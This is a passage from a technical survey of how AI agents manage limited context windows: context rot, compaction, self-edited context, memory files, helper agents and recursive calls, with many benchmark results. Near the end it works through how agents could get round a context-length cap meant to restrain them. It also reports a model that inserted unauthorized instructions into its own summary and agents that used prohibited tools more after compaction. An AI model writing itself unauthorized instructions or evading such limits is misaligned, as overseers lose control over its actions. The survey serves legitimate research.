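Models often become less reliable as their context windows fill up, a problem that developers call context rot. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures this in agents by keeping a task's instructions the same and adding more material for the agent to search. In one task, the agent collects the details of final exams from a university's course site and email, then enters them in a spreadsheet. Larger versions of the task have more courses and more irrelevant messages. A version's size is the number of tokens in all the tool output that the agent would need to read. The benchmark has 15 tasks in seven sizes, with five versions of each task at each size.

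| Model | Window | Success at 8K | At 32K | At 128K | At 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Running out of space in the context window explains only part of the decline. At 128K, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded a third as often as at 8K, although its average run filled only about a tenth of its window. Agents stopped exploring too soon and forgot parts of their instructions. One looked at the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200, found none that qualified and gave up. Another correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. However, larger versions of a task also contain more items to get right, and one mistake fails the whole task,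 so some decline would occur even without context rot.

Agents did better when less text entered their context window. Zeng and colleagues let models write programs that called the tools and returned only the final result. At 128K, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and shortened its average run from 141,000 tokens to 102,000. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 10.7% to 24.0%. The programs may also have helped by searching more thoroughly, such as by fetching every page of a catalogue.

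An agent's own mistakes can do particular harm if they stay in view. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that real models do worse because their accuracy per step falls as the task goes on.

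The test required no planning. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number, and at every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Without a chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was almost perfect on the first step but had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. When all the past answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in those large models. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more of them.

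Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in their test. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether all the earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that answered without reasoning first. Most current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in them, but Sinha and colleagues still report it as a significant cause of failure on agent benchmarks such as WebShop, a simulated online shop.

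Both effects weaken the case for a cap, because an agent that has to discard old tool output and failed attempts may work better. In tests by Belcak and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues with a limit of 24,000 tokens, nearly 5 percentage points more than with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.4 points with a limit of 48,000 tokens.

### Document questions and engineering on the same budgets

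*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is the most direct comparison of document work and agent work under the same caps. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with context budgets from 8K to 512K tokens. The document test, OfficeQA Pro v2, has 90 questions about US federal receipts and expenditures, which the agent answers by searching and reading a large collection of documents. The engineering test, MLE-bench Lite, has 22 machine-learning competitions in which the agent examines data, writes and debugs code, and submits predictions.

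The researchers compared two ways of staying within each budget. In one, the harness summarized the older history when the context reached 80% of the budget, and kept the initial instructions and the ten latest events word for word. In the other, the model chose what to summarize and when. It could see how full its context was, and the researchers told it to consider summarizing only once the context was 85% full. The harness archived whatever the model removed, so the model could retrieve it later.

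With a budget of 32K tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% of the document questions when the harness managed the context and 56% when the model managed it. Kimi K3 gained much less from managing its own context, rising from 41% to 43% at 32K and from 52% to 57% at 64K. Doubling the budget helped Kimi K3 more, adding 11 points when the harness managed the context and 14 when the model did. At 32K, Kimi K3 also processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse managing its own context than with the harness's summaries until the budget was large.

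The choice of method mattered much less on the engineering test, and only at the smallest budgets. Devoto and colleagues think this is probably because its competitions need far less context.

The models used their control over the context very differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted in 42% to 53% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 4%. Compaction typically shrank GPT-6.1 Sol's context to about a quarter of its size, and the model went back to the archived text after 19% of its compactions. When warned that its 64K budget was nearly full, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave an answer and stopped.

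Without the instruction to wait until the context was 85% full, some models compacted much earlier. With a 128K budget, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of the budget instead of 84%. At budgets of 128K and above, compacting early lowered the scores of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 8 points compared with having the harness trigger compaction. So the same cap can have quite different effects depending on the model and one line of its instructions.

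Devoto and colleagues warn that both benchmarks are small, so minor differences may be due to chance. Shrinking the context budget also only simulates a longer task. When a request exceeded the budget, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, and it counted a run as wrong after three failures. This procedure may have affected the scores. The researchers don't know how the four models were trained, and they only conjecture that GPT-6.1 Sol did best because OpenAI trained it to manage context.

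The 21% is surprisingly low, given that GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing on document questions with half the budget. A likely reason is that the two harnesses let different amounts of text into the window. Belcak and colleagues limited each read to about 2,000 tokens and told the model to read only what it needed. The NVIDIA harness kept the ten latest events in full, which on OfficeQA Pro can include long documents. In a separate test with Qwen3.6-27B at 32K, the text that stayed unchanged after a compaction averaged about 10,000 tokens, or 60% of the prompt. Keeping recent events in full may therefore have lowered the score as much as the budget did.

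Belcak and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a much smaller difference. In FRAMES, an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia and combining up to 15 articles. Both models lost between 1.3 and 3.7 points at every limit from 16K to 48K. On SWE-bench Verified, both models did as well or better under the same limits, except that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.2 points at 16K. In both studies, a tight window hurt research across many documents more than it hurt programming.

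A tight cap does restrain agents that run on weaker models. Belcak and colleagues also ran five open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified with a 16K-token context limit. Four of them lost between 4 and 13 points, and Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% because its long outputs left too little room to make progress between summaries. At 32K, three of the five stayed within a point of their uncapped scores. But a provider's cap doesn't bind people who run open-weight models themselves, so it would mostly apply to the stronger models, whose scores drop the least.

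A 32K cap with ordinary summaries could therefore severely impair document research while barely limiting engineering agents. A better harness would recover much of the document work, but agents could use it too. The engineering result may not hold for projects that last weeks. Each competition in MLE-bench Lite is self-contained, and an agent can reopen its code and results from disk, whereas a long project also depends on past decisions and failed attempts that may be unrecorded.

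## Summarizing the history to keep working in a small window

Under a tight context cap, an agent remembers its past decisions and failed attempts mainly by summarizing them, so how much the cap limits the agent depends on how good its summaries are.

### How a compaction works

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, set out the full procedure for a coding agent with a context budget of 80K tokens:

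1. The harness checks after each action how much room is left. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the length of the longest response it allows, it starts a compaction.
2. It adds a fixed instruction to the end of the history. The instruction asks the model for a summary under nine headings, including the user's request, the files involved, errors and how the model dealt with them, and pending tasks. The model should include exact commands and error messages if later work depends on them.
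3. The harness keeps the system prompt and the latest two actions with their results word for word, and deletes the rest.
4. It starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and those two actions. A short message tells the model that it is resuming earlier work and should trust the recent actions over the summary if they differ.

Commercial harnesses follow the same pattern with different settings. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) logged every request that several of these harnesses sent. With the window set to 200,000 tokens, Claude Code compacted at about 168,000 and Codex at about 145,000. Claude Code clears old tool results before summarizing, and Codex keeps the user's most recent messages.

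The choice of summarizer can change how many tasks an agent solves. Li and colleagues kept the coding model fixed and tried three models as summarizers, with about one compaction per task. The agent solved 49.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best.

### Training models to compact

In 2025, researchers began to include compaction in training. Li and colleagues describe ReSum as training an agent to continue from summaries without training the summarizer. SUPO uses reinforcement learning to train one model both to write the summaries and to continue from them. Context-Folding lets the model open a branch for a sub-task and return with a short message, after which the harness deletes the branch. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) reports that this kept the main thread near 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000. Training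 penalized the model if it strayed from the sub-task, made failed tool calls, or let the main thread fill more than half its limit without branching.

OpenAI released a model trained this way in November 2025. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, over millions of tokens. The news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the model had worked on one task for more than 24 hours in internal tests. OpenAI gave no details of the workloads, so the claim can't be converted into a time horizon.

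This kind of training is difficult because the model writes part of its own future input. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can collapse. Poor summaries leave out what the agent needs, the resulting failures give a misleading training signal, and the next version of the model writes worse summaries. Because summaries are short, they also receive little of the training signal, about 10% if they make up 10% of the tokens. *FoldAct* therefore gives summaries their own reward, adding 0.2 when the agent succeeds using a summary and subtracting 0.2 when the model writes one before it has any information to summarize. It also trains the model to act on a summary much as it would on the full history.

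Li and colleagues use no separate reward for summaries, because a hand-made measure of quality might not capture which details the agent will need. The only reward is whether the agent completes the task, and it applies to the summaries as well as the actions. A second model, the critic, predicts the final result from the current context. Training then favours tokens that led to a better result than the critic predicted. That difference is the advantage, and *CompactionRL* scales it by distance from the end of the task:

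adjusted advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the segment

A segment is either a stretch of work between compactions or a single summary, N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments, and γλ is a discount factor just below 1. Without the correction, training would treat an early summary as if the task had ended right after it. Removing the correction lowered the SWE-bench score by 3.4 points.

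The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Each run with compaction could use it up to three times.

| Training | Window in the test | Compaction in the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 80K | No | 57.8% | 18.0% |
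| No reinforcement learning | 80K | Yes | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 80K | Yes | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction, at 160K | 160K | No | 64.0% | 22.1% |
| CompactionRL | 80K | Yes | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The model trained to compact did better with an 80K window than the same model trained and tested with 160K. Learning to summarize therefore helped more on these tasks than doubling the window. Without such training, compaction can hurt performance. GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, solved 52.5% of the SWE-bench tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 48.2% when the harness also compacted its history. CompactionRL raised the score with compaction to 56.0%.

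Outsiders can afford to add this training to an open-weight model. The run for GLM-4.5-Air took 1,472 GPU-hours, or about $4,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is close to the estimated cost of extending Llama 3.1's window to a million tokens. The training of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, already includes the method.

### Models that edit their own context

A model can also manage its context without a fixed procedure. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes copying the context into a file that the model can edit with ordinary shell commands. The file's contents become the model's context on the next call. The model can delete a useless search result, correct one number in a table or write a program that shortens every long output. Existing models could do this without further training.

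To test context management separately from reasoning, Shao and colleagues built ContextBench, a set of four simple tasks. The model has to keep marked lines exactly while discarding filler, update a 16×16 Sudoku board one move at a time, recall stored values of 24 random words, or answer questions about service logs. They gave GPT-5.4 a 32K-token limit and up to 24 times that much text (about 786,000 tokens). None of the existing methods they tried was perfect on all four tasks. Summaries lost or invented marked lines, and most other methods had to rewrite the whole Sudoku board to change one cell.

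A model can learn much of the skill from written advice. With no guidance on managing its context, the open model Qwen3.6-27B answered 38.3% of the stored-value questions correctly. It answered 74.2% correctly with instructions that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote and refined by studying Qwen's attempts.

Under a 32K limit, the same open model also did well on BrowseComp-Plus, a realistic deep-research test of 830 questions. It scored 59.4% when it edited its own context, compared with about 53% when it used summaries like those in Codex, which also took more computation. In ten EdgeBench tasks, agents spend up to 12 hours improving a program, such as a route planner for delivery vehicles, and receive a score for each version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.0 out of 100 when it edited its context and 42.3 when it used summaries. A 32K window is therefore enough for up to 12 hours of useful work when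 the program and its scores remain available.

Shao and colleagues also ran a 24-hour task in which six agents sped up a set of connected software packages. Agents that edited their contexts achieved a 65% greater speedup than agents that used summaries, at the same cost. Their windows held 272K tokens, so this result is only weak evidence of how the two methods would compare under a tight cap.

One model can direct many others from a very small context. In runs on mathematical optimization problems, the main model kept a scoreboard of its helpers and updated it in place 163 times, while the main model's context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. One version of the scoreboard listed 21 launched helpers, five of them still running.

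Smaller models are worse at editing their own context. Qwen3.5-9B scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus when it edited its context and 34.7% when it used summaries. Reinforcement learning raised both scores to about 42%, so the weakness came largely from a lack of training.

Busch and colleagues tested seven current models with a simpler method. Their agent, CTXAgent, has one tool that replaces most of the history with a summary and another that replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. They instructed the model, in a paragraph of guidance, to summarize when it finishes a substantial piece of work. The sessions had 101 to 115 requests and mixed programming exercises with multi-step scientific coding problems. The table compares each model with and without these tools.

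| Model | Summaries per session | Largest context, with tools | Largest context, without | Scientific steps solved, with tools | Scientific steps solved, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.7 | 77K | 244K | 77 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.7 | 90K | 289K | 71 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 90K | 293K | 71 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7 | 151K | 337K | 70 of 80 | 69 of 80 |
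| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 202K | 333K | 65 of 80 | 73 of 80 |

The other two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder, never wrote a summary in these sessions. Opus 5.5 compacted more often here than in NVIDIA's budget tests, where it rarely did so. The clear breaks between tasks and the advice to summarize at them may explain the difference.

The models had million-token windows, so they did not have to keep their contexts small, but doing so saved money. Opus 5.5 cost 43% less per session with the tools than without them. In one session of 212 requests, which produced about 1.5 million tokens of history, it compacted its context 11 times and never held more than 96K tokens.

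### Lost details and invented plans

Li and colleagues identify three common faults in bad summaries. Some give the wrong cause for a failed test. Some describe a temporary debugging change as the finished solution. Others list a task as complete because the tests pass, although the program still breaks one of the user's requirements. In one run, the summary listed a database failure as current even though the test had since passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

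Summaries can also contain plans that nobody asked for. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them. They then checked 26,881 entries in summaries written with the prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, and counted an entry as unsupported if neither the tool results nor the previous summary contained a basis for it.

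| Part of the summary | Unsupported entries |
|---|---|
| Exact names and identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

These figures are not error rates, because a sensible plan to run the tests next would count as unsupported, and the automatic judge tended to undercount support. But Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Only four of those entries had support in the tool results. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen did not compare the traced failures with uncompacted runs, so an agent with its full history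 might have made some of the same mistakes.

The evidence on dropped instructions is mixed. In the sessions of 101 to 115 requests, Busch and colleagues made about 1,700 checks on information from before a compaction, and the agents passed every one. In their guidance for CTXAgent, they told the model to preserve facts and standing instructions from the user, and the facts were easy to recognize as important. They also cite two 2026 papers with worse results. *Lost in Context Compaction* found that side constraints, which limit how an agent may do its task, survived only about 17% of the time. *Governance Decay* found that agents used prohibited tools more often after compaction. A cap meant as a safety measure could therefore make agents less likely to follow safety instructions, unless the harness keeps those instructions outside the text it summarizes.

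A model can use a summary to give itself new instructions. Shao and colleagues cite a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a model inserted unauthorized instructions into its own summary, and those instructions affected its later work. With a smaller window, the model has to summarize more often, so it has more opportunities to do this.

One way to avoid invented content is to delete old text without summarizing it. Semenov and Dorofeev have the agent label each stretch of work as exploration or action. When the context exceeds its limit, software removes the oldest actions first, because their effects are already in the files. One session completed 89 tasks in a row, using 80 million tokens in total with the context limited to 80,000. Its accuracy was not measurably lower than that of separate sessions. But each task could also be done on its own, so the agent needed little from the earlier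 ones.

### Lower consistency and extra steps

Two studies from August and September 2026 measured what happens to agents as the window shrinks. Both used AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which agents carry out tasks such as sending messages. The applications keep their data, so an agent that loses a fact can usually look it up again.

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), Min, Wu and colleagues ran the open model MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks. Success fell as the context budget shrank, most of all on tasks that took many steps with the full history. Summarizing the history was no better than dropping the oldest messages at budgets of 16K, 8K and 4K. At the smallest budget, below 4K, the success rate was 72.8% with summaries and 42.2% with dropped messages.

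The researchers then examined 590 compactions by restoring the applications to the same state and letting the agent continue with either the original text or the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or caused an error about 11 more times per 100 than with the original text. From the second action on, the agent repeated more of its earlier calls. Agents with summaries also had trouble recognizing that they had finished. At the point where the original run had ended, they stopped in 44.6% of samples at a 2K budget, compared with 66.6% with the full history.

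*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) ran each of 90 tasks three times. As the window shrank, agents took more steps, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share they solved at least once. Arithmetic explains part of this difference. If an agent's chance of solving a task falls from 90% to 70%, its chance of solving it three times in a row falls from 73% to 34%, but its chance of solving it at least once in three runs falls only from 99.9% to 97%. A cap on context length would therefore make an agent unreliable at many tasks before it made those tasks impossible.

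The loss depends heavily on the instructions for writing the summary. Min and colleagues found the compactions that did the most harm, had a model work out what was wrong with each summary, and revised the relevant parts of the summary prompt. They then tested the new prompt on 168 new tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent keeps | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
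| Full history | 84.1% | 78.6% | 12.1 |
| Only the most recent text | 53.2% | 45.2% | 30.0 |
| Summary, OpenClaw's prompt | 78.6% | 68.5% | 17.0 |
| Summary, revised prompt | 84.7% | 79.8% | 16.6 |

The revised prompt restored all the lost success but removed few of the extra steps. In the August study, the effect was even larger for another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code. It solved 82.7% of tasks with its full history. With a window of about 4,000 tokens, it solved 46.1% using OpenClaw's prompt and 84.5% using a revised one.

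These tasks are short. With the full history, GPT-5.6 Luna's context peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, so a 32K cap would rarely have triggered a compaction. The studies show how compaction fails, but not how much a realistic cap would reduce success on a task lasting several days.

### How losses accumulate over a long task

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a task produces 1 million tokens, the harness compacts when the window is 80% full, and the standing prompt and each summary take up 2,000 tokens each. With a window of W tokens, the first compaction comes after 0.8W − 2,000 tokens of work, and each later one after another 0.8W − 4,000. The total number is

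n = 1 + (1,000,000 − (0.8W − 2,000)) / (0.8W − 4,000), rounded down

A 32,000-token window needs 46 compactions, and a 512,000-token window needs 2. If each compaction independently keeps everything vital with probability q, the chance that the agent has lost nothing vital after n compactions is q^n.

| Window | Compactions | q = 95% | q = 98% | q = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 46 | 9% | 39% | 79% |
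| 200,000 tokens | 6 | 74% | 89% | 97% |
| 512,000 tokens | 2 | 90% | 96% | 99% |

A cap therefore reduces reliability, especially on long jobs, though better summaries reduce the effect. If each compaction has a 98% chance of keeping everything vital (q = 98%), a task that produces 100,000 tokens in the 32,000-token window needs only 4 compactions and has a 92% chance of losing nothing vital. A limit should affect long jobs more than short ones, as this one does, but it affects a chain of thought or a document review that produces a million tokens as much as an agent that produces as many.

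The independence assumption matters a lot. If nine tasks in ten never lose anything vital and the tenth has a 20% chance of a loss at each compaction, the average is still 2%, but about 90% of tasks would get through 46 compactions intact instead of 39%. The September study gives some idea of how harm is distributed. Min and colleagues took 197 compactions from 82 runs and continued each one nine times from the original text and nine times from the summary. Most compactions added steps, but only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Some harm occurred in 34 of the 82 runs, so it was not confined to a few difficult tasks.

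They also proved, without assuming independence, that the total drop in success from compaction equals the expected sum of the drops at the individual compactions, provided each drop is measured with no further compaction afterwards. An operator could therefore estimate how much a cap lowers success by sampling compactions from real runs.

The agent can also recover from many losses. If it notices three quarters of them and looks up the missing information, a 2% loss rate becomes 0.5%, and the chance of finishing the million-token task in the small window without a lasting loss rises from 39% to 79%. This recovery takes extra steps, as it did in AppWorld.

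The calculation may also make large windows look better than they are, because it assumes that all compactions are equally reliable. Each summary replaces about 12 times its own length in the 32,000-token window, but about 200 times its length in the 512,000-token window, where it could easily omit more.

Measured differences between window sizes are much smaller than the calculation suggests. Shao and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on the 12-hour EdgeBench tasks with 32K and 128K budgets.

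| Method | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Harness summarizes the history | 42.3 | 47.8 |
| Model edits its own context | 44.6 | 47.3 |
| Model edits its own context and uses helpers | 44.2 | 50.2 |

The smaller budget lowered scores by 5.5 points with summaries and by 2.7 when the model edited its own context. It lowered them by 6 points with helpers, because the helpers were useful only at the larger budget. The comparison used only ten of the benchmark's tasks, so the differences are rough. As in MLE-bench Lite, the agent can also reopen its work from disk, so a cap may hurt performance more on projects that depend on decisions the agent didn't record.

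## Keeping information outside the window

An agent depends less on its summaries if it records decisions as it makes them and keeps the full record somewhere it can consult. It can also hand parts of the work to other agents with their own windows, or keep past information inside the model as numbers instead of text. In principle, a model with a small window and external memory can compute anything a Turing machine can. A developer who wants a window cap to limit an agent would therefore have to restrict these methods too.

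### Notes and files

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. It divides the context window into fixed instructions, notes that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then save important facts to its notes or to a searchable database. When the window is full, the software replaces about half of the contents with a summary. The removed messages stay in a second database, which the model can search at any time.

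In one test, the model was asked about a detail from one of five earlier chats. GPT-4, which then had a window of 8,192 tokens, answered 32.1% of questions correctly from a summary of the chats and 92.5% when it could search the full text. Another test used 140 pairs of random codes, in which looking up one code could return another that also had to be looked up. GPT-4 alone never reached the answer when it had to follow three such links, but with MemGPT it reliably followed four. All 140 pairs fit in its window, so in that test the gain came from searching repeatedly rather than from having more memory.

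Storage is useful only if the agent searches it. Packer and colleagues found that MemGPT often stopped going through search results before it reached the right document. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory blindness", a related problem in which an agent doesn't search for a fact because nothing in its window indicates that the fact is stored. Current models differ in how often they reopen archived text. In the NVIDIA tests, GPT-6.1 Sol did so after 19% of its compactions, but Devoto and colleagues report only 7% for Kimi K3 and 3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The low figures could mean that these models overlooked stored facts, or that their summaries already contained what they needed.

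Anthropic and OpenAI now use simpler versions of this idea. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files that persist between sessions and that it can create, read, update and delete. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes Claude using such notes while playing Pokémon for thousands of steps. It drew maps of explored areas, counted the levels its Pokémon had gained towards a target and listed which attacks worked on which opponents. After each context reset, it read the notes and resumed training sessions that lasted hours. The forum post *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex* describes an optional mode in which OpenAI's coding agent saves notes, retrieves older history and opens a new context window when it chooses.

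Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test of multi-step search in which clearing old tool results from the window improved performance by 29%. Adding notes through the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%, so performance was about 8% higher than with clearing alone (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08). Anthropic gave no baseline score, so the number of additional tasks solved is unknown.

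Mistakes can also persist in a record. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing one of the original Pokémon games. The model spent many hours looking for tea as if the game required it, but only a 2004 remake does. If an agent writes such a mistake in its notes, it will remain there after every reset.

Removing the memory tool would not stop a coding agent from taking notes, because it can write them in any file it is allowed to edit, including as comments in code. Anthropic's tool also stores its files on the customer's systems, so Anthropic can see what Claude reads and writes but doesn't control the storage. An effective rule would have to stop an agent from reading anything it wrote in an earlier session. The agent could then no longer maintain its own code or revise its own reports, and chat assistants would lose their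 users' preferences.

### Helper agents

A main agent can give each part of a job to a helper that starts with an empty window. Anthropic describes helpers that use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. According to the guide *Context Engineering*, Anthropic's research system with helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent. The extra window space accounts for only part of that gain, because several agents also read and reason more in total than one does.

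For example, suppose every window is capped at 32,000 tokens, each helper works through 30,000 and reports back in 1,500, and the main agent has 20,000 tokens free for reports. It can take in 13 reports, which cover 390,000 tokens of work. If each helper directs 13 helpers of its own, the 169 agents at the bottom cover about 5 million tokens, and no window exceeds the cap. More detail is lost, however, because each report to the main agent now condenses 390,000 tokens into 1,500.

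A tight cap may still make helpers less useful. In the EdgeBench tests, helpers raised scores with a budget of 128K tokens but not with 32K. The helpers' reports take up space in the main window, and the main agent has to describe each sub-task well enough for a helper that knows nothing else about the project.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a program do the delegating. Their method works as follows:

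1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the input is, shows it the opening words and explains how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code that searches the input or splits it up. The code can call a language model on any piece, including inside a loop.
3. The results stay in variables, and only a shortened version of what the code prints enters the main model's window.
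4. The model continues until it has an answer, which can itself be a variable longer than the window.

A model can call helpers thousands of times by writing a short loop, whereas writing out every request would limit it to as many as fit in its output. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to a 32,000-token window, the main model gets at most 32 turns, but that doesn't limit how many calls its code can make in each turn.

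Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. On its own, GPT-5 could take up to 272,000 tokens of input. They also tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with the input saved as a file. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | OpenCode with a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
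| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Totals over a long list (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding matching pairs in a list (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions because the documents didn't fit in its context window. The recursive model cost $0.99 per question on average, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once. But the ordinary coding agent did slightly better, so a file and a few search commands are enough for this kind of search.

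Recursion helped most on the task that required comparing pairs. GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right on it, even though the input fit easily in its window. The recursive model's score rose from 58.0 with one level of calls to 76.0 with three. Finding contradictions in a case file also involves comparing pairs, so recursion might allow some of the document work that a tight context cap would otherwise prevent.

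The method helped less with long reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of many dependent steps, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised those two scores to 32.0% and 46.0%. A model that has to reason through small calls therefore depends heavily on dividing the problem well, and it also has to write working code. Qwen3-Coder, the other main model in the study, made many more syntax errors than GPT-5 and often did worse with deeper recursion. Shao and colleagues add that whatever the main model retrieves still accumulates in its window, so a long enough job needs some other way to clear it.

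Training can improve these skills cheaply. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on records of 1,000 runs in which Qwen3-Coder had worked recursively, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. The training took 48 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost about $144 at $3 per hour. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 64K tokens, and it improved on texts of up to a million tokens. A cap on the length of training sequences would not have prevented this improvement, because the model never has to read the whole text in one call.

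To close this route, a provider would have to stop programs from sending the model text that came from an earlier call, or limit how many calls belong to one job. To the provider, a call from a helper looks much like any other request. Businesses also use many separate calls to translate a manual chapter by chapter or to sort thousands of support emails. Blocking code execution would stop recursive models that run on the provider's own systems, but customers could still run the loop on their own computers. It would also take data analysis away from everyone else.

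### Memory inside the model

A model can also store earlier information in its internal numbers. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this latent memory and includes the KV cache, other internal states and learned summary vectors in the category. A second model makes summary vectors by condensing a passage into a few lists of numbers, which the main model processes as if they were tokens. Each list can contain thousands of numbers, so ten lists can convey far more than ten words, but a token limit might count them as only ten tokens.

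Compressing or pruning the KV cache also makes it unclear how to count the tokens in the window. DeepSeek-V4 merges the stored entries of old tokens, and NVIDIA's SideQuest has the model choose which entries to delete. If a model has read 300,000 tokens but its server keeps entries for only 30,000, a regulator has to decide which number to count as the window.

Stored entries can also preserve traces of deleted text. When an agent deletes a passage from the middle of its context, the server normally recomputes the keys and values of everything after it. Shao and colleagues instead kept the old ones, which the model had computed while it could still attend to the deleted passage. This reduced the server's computation by 35% without lowering performance, and they note that the leftover information can even help. Devoto and colleagues tried the same approach with Qwen3.6-27B and saved 4% to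 15% of prefill computation, with no measurable change in accuracy. In the MEMENTO experiments, accuracy dropped sharply when the model had only the words of its summaries, which shows how much such traces can matter.

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. In its simplest form, each head keeps a square table of numbers S and updates it for every token:

S ← S + v kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and v kᵀ is the table of all products of their entries. To read from S, the head multiplies it by a new token's query q. The result is the sum of all past values, each weighted by how closely its key matches q. If the keys are perpendicular to one another, the head can recover each value exactly. A head of size 128 has room for only 128 perpendicular keys, so in longer texts the values start to blend.

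With 32 layers and 32 heads of size 128 in each, the tables take up

32 × 32 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes = 32 MiB

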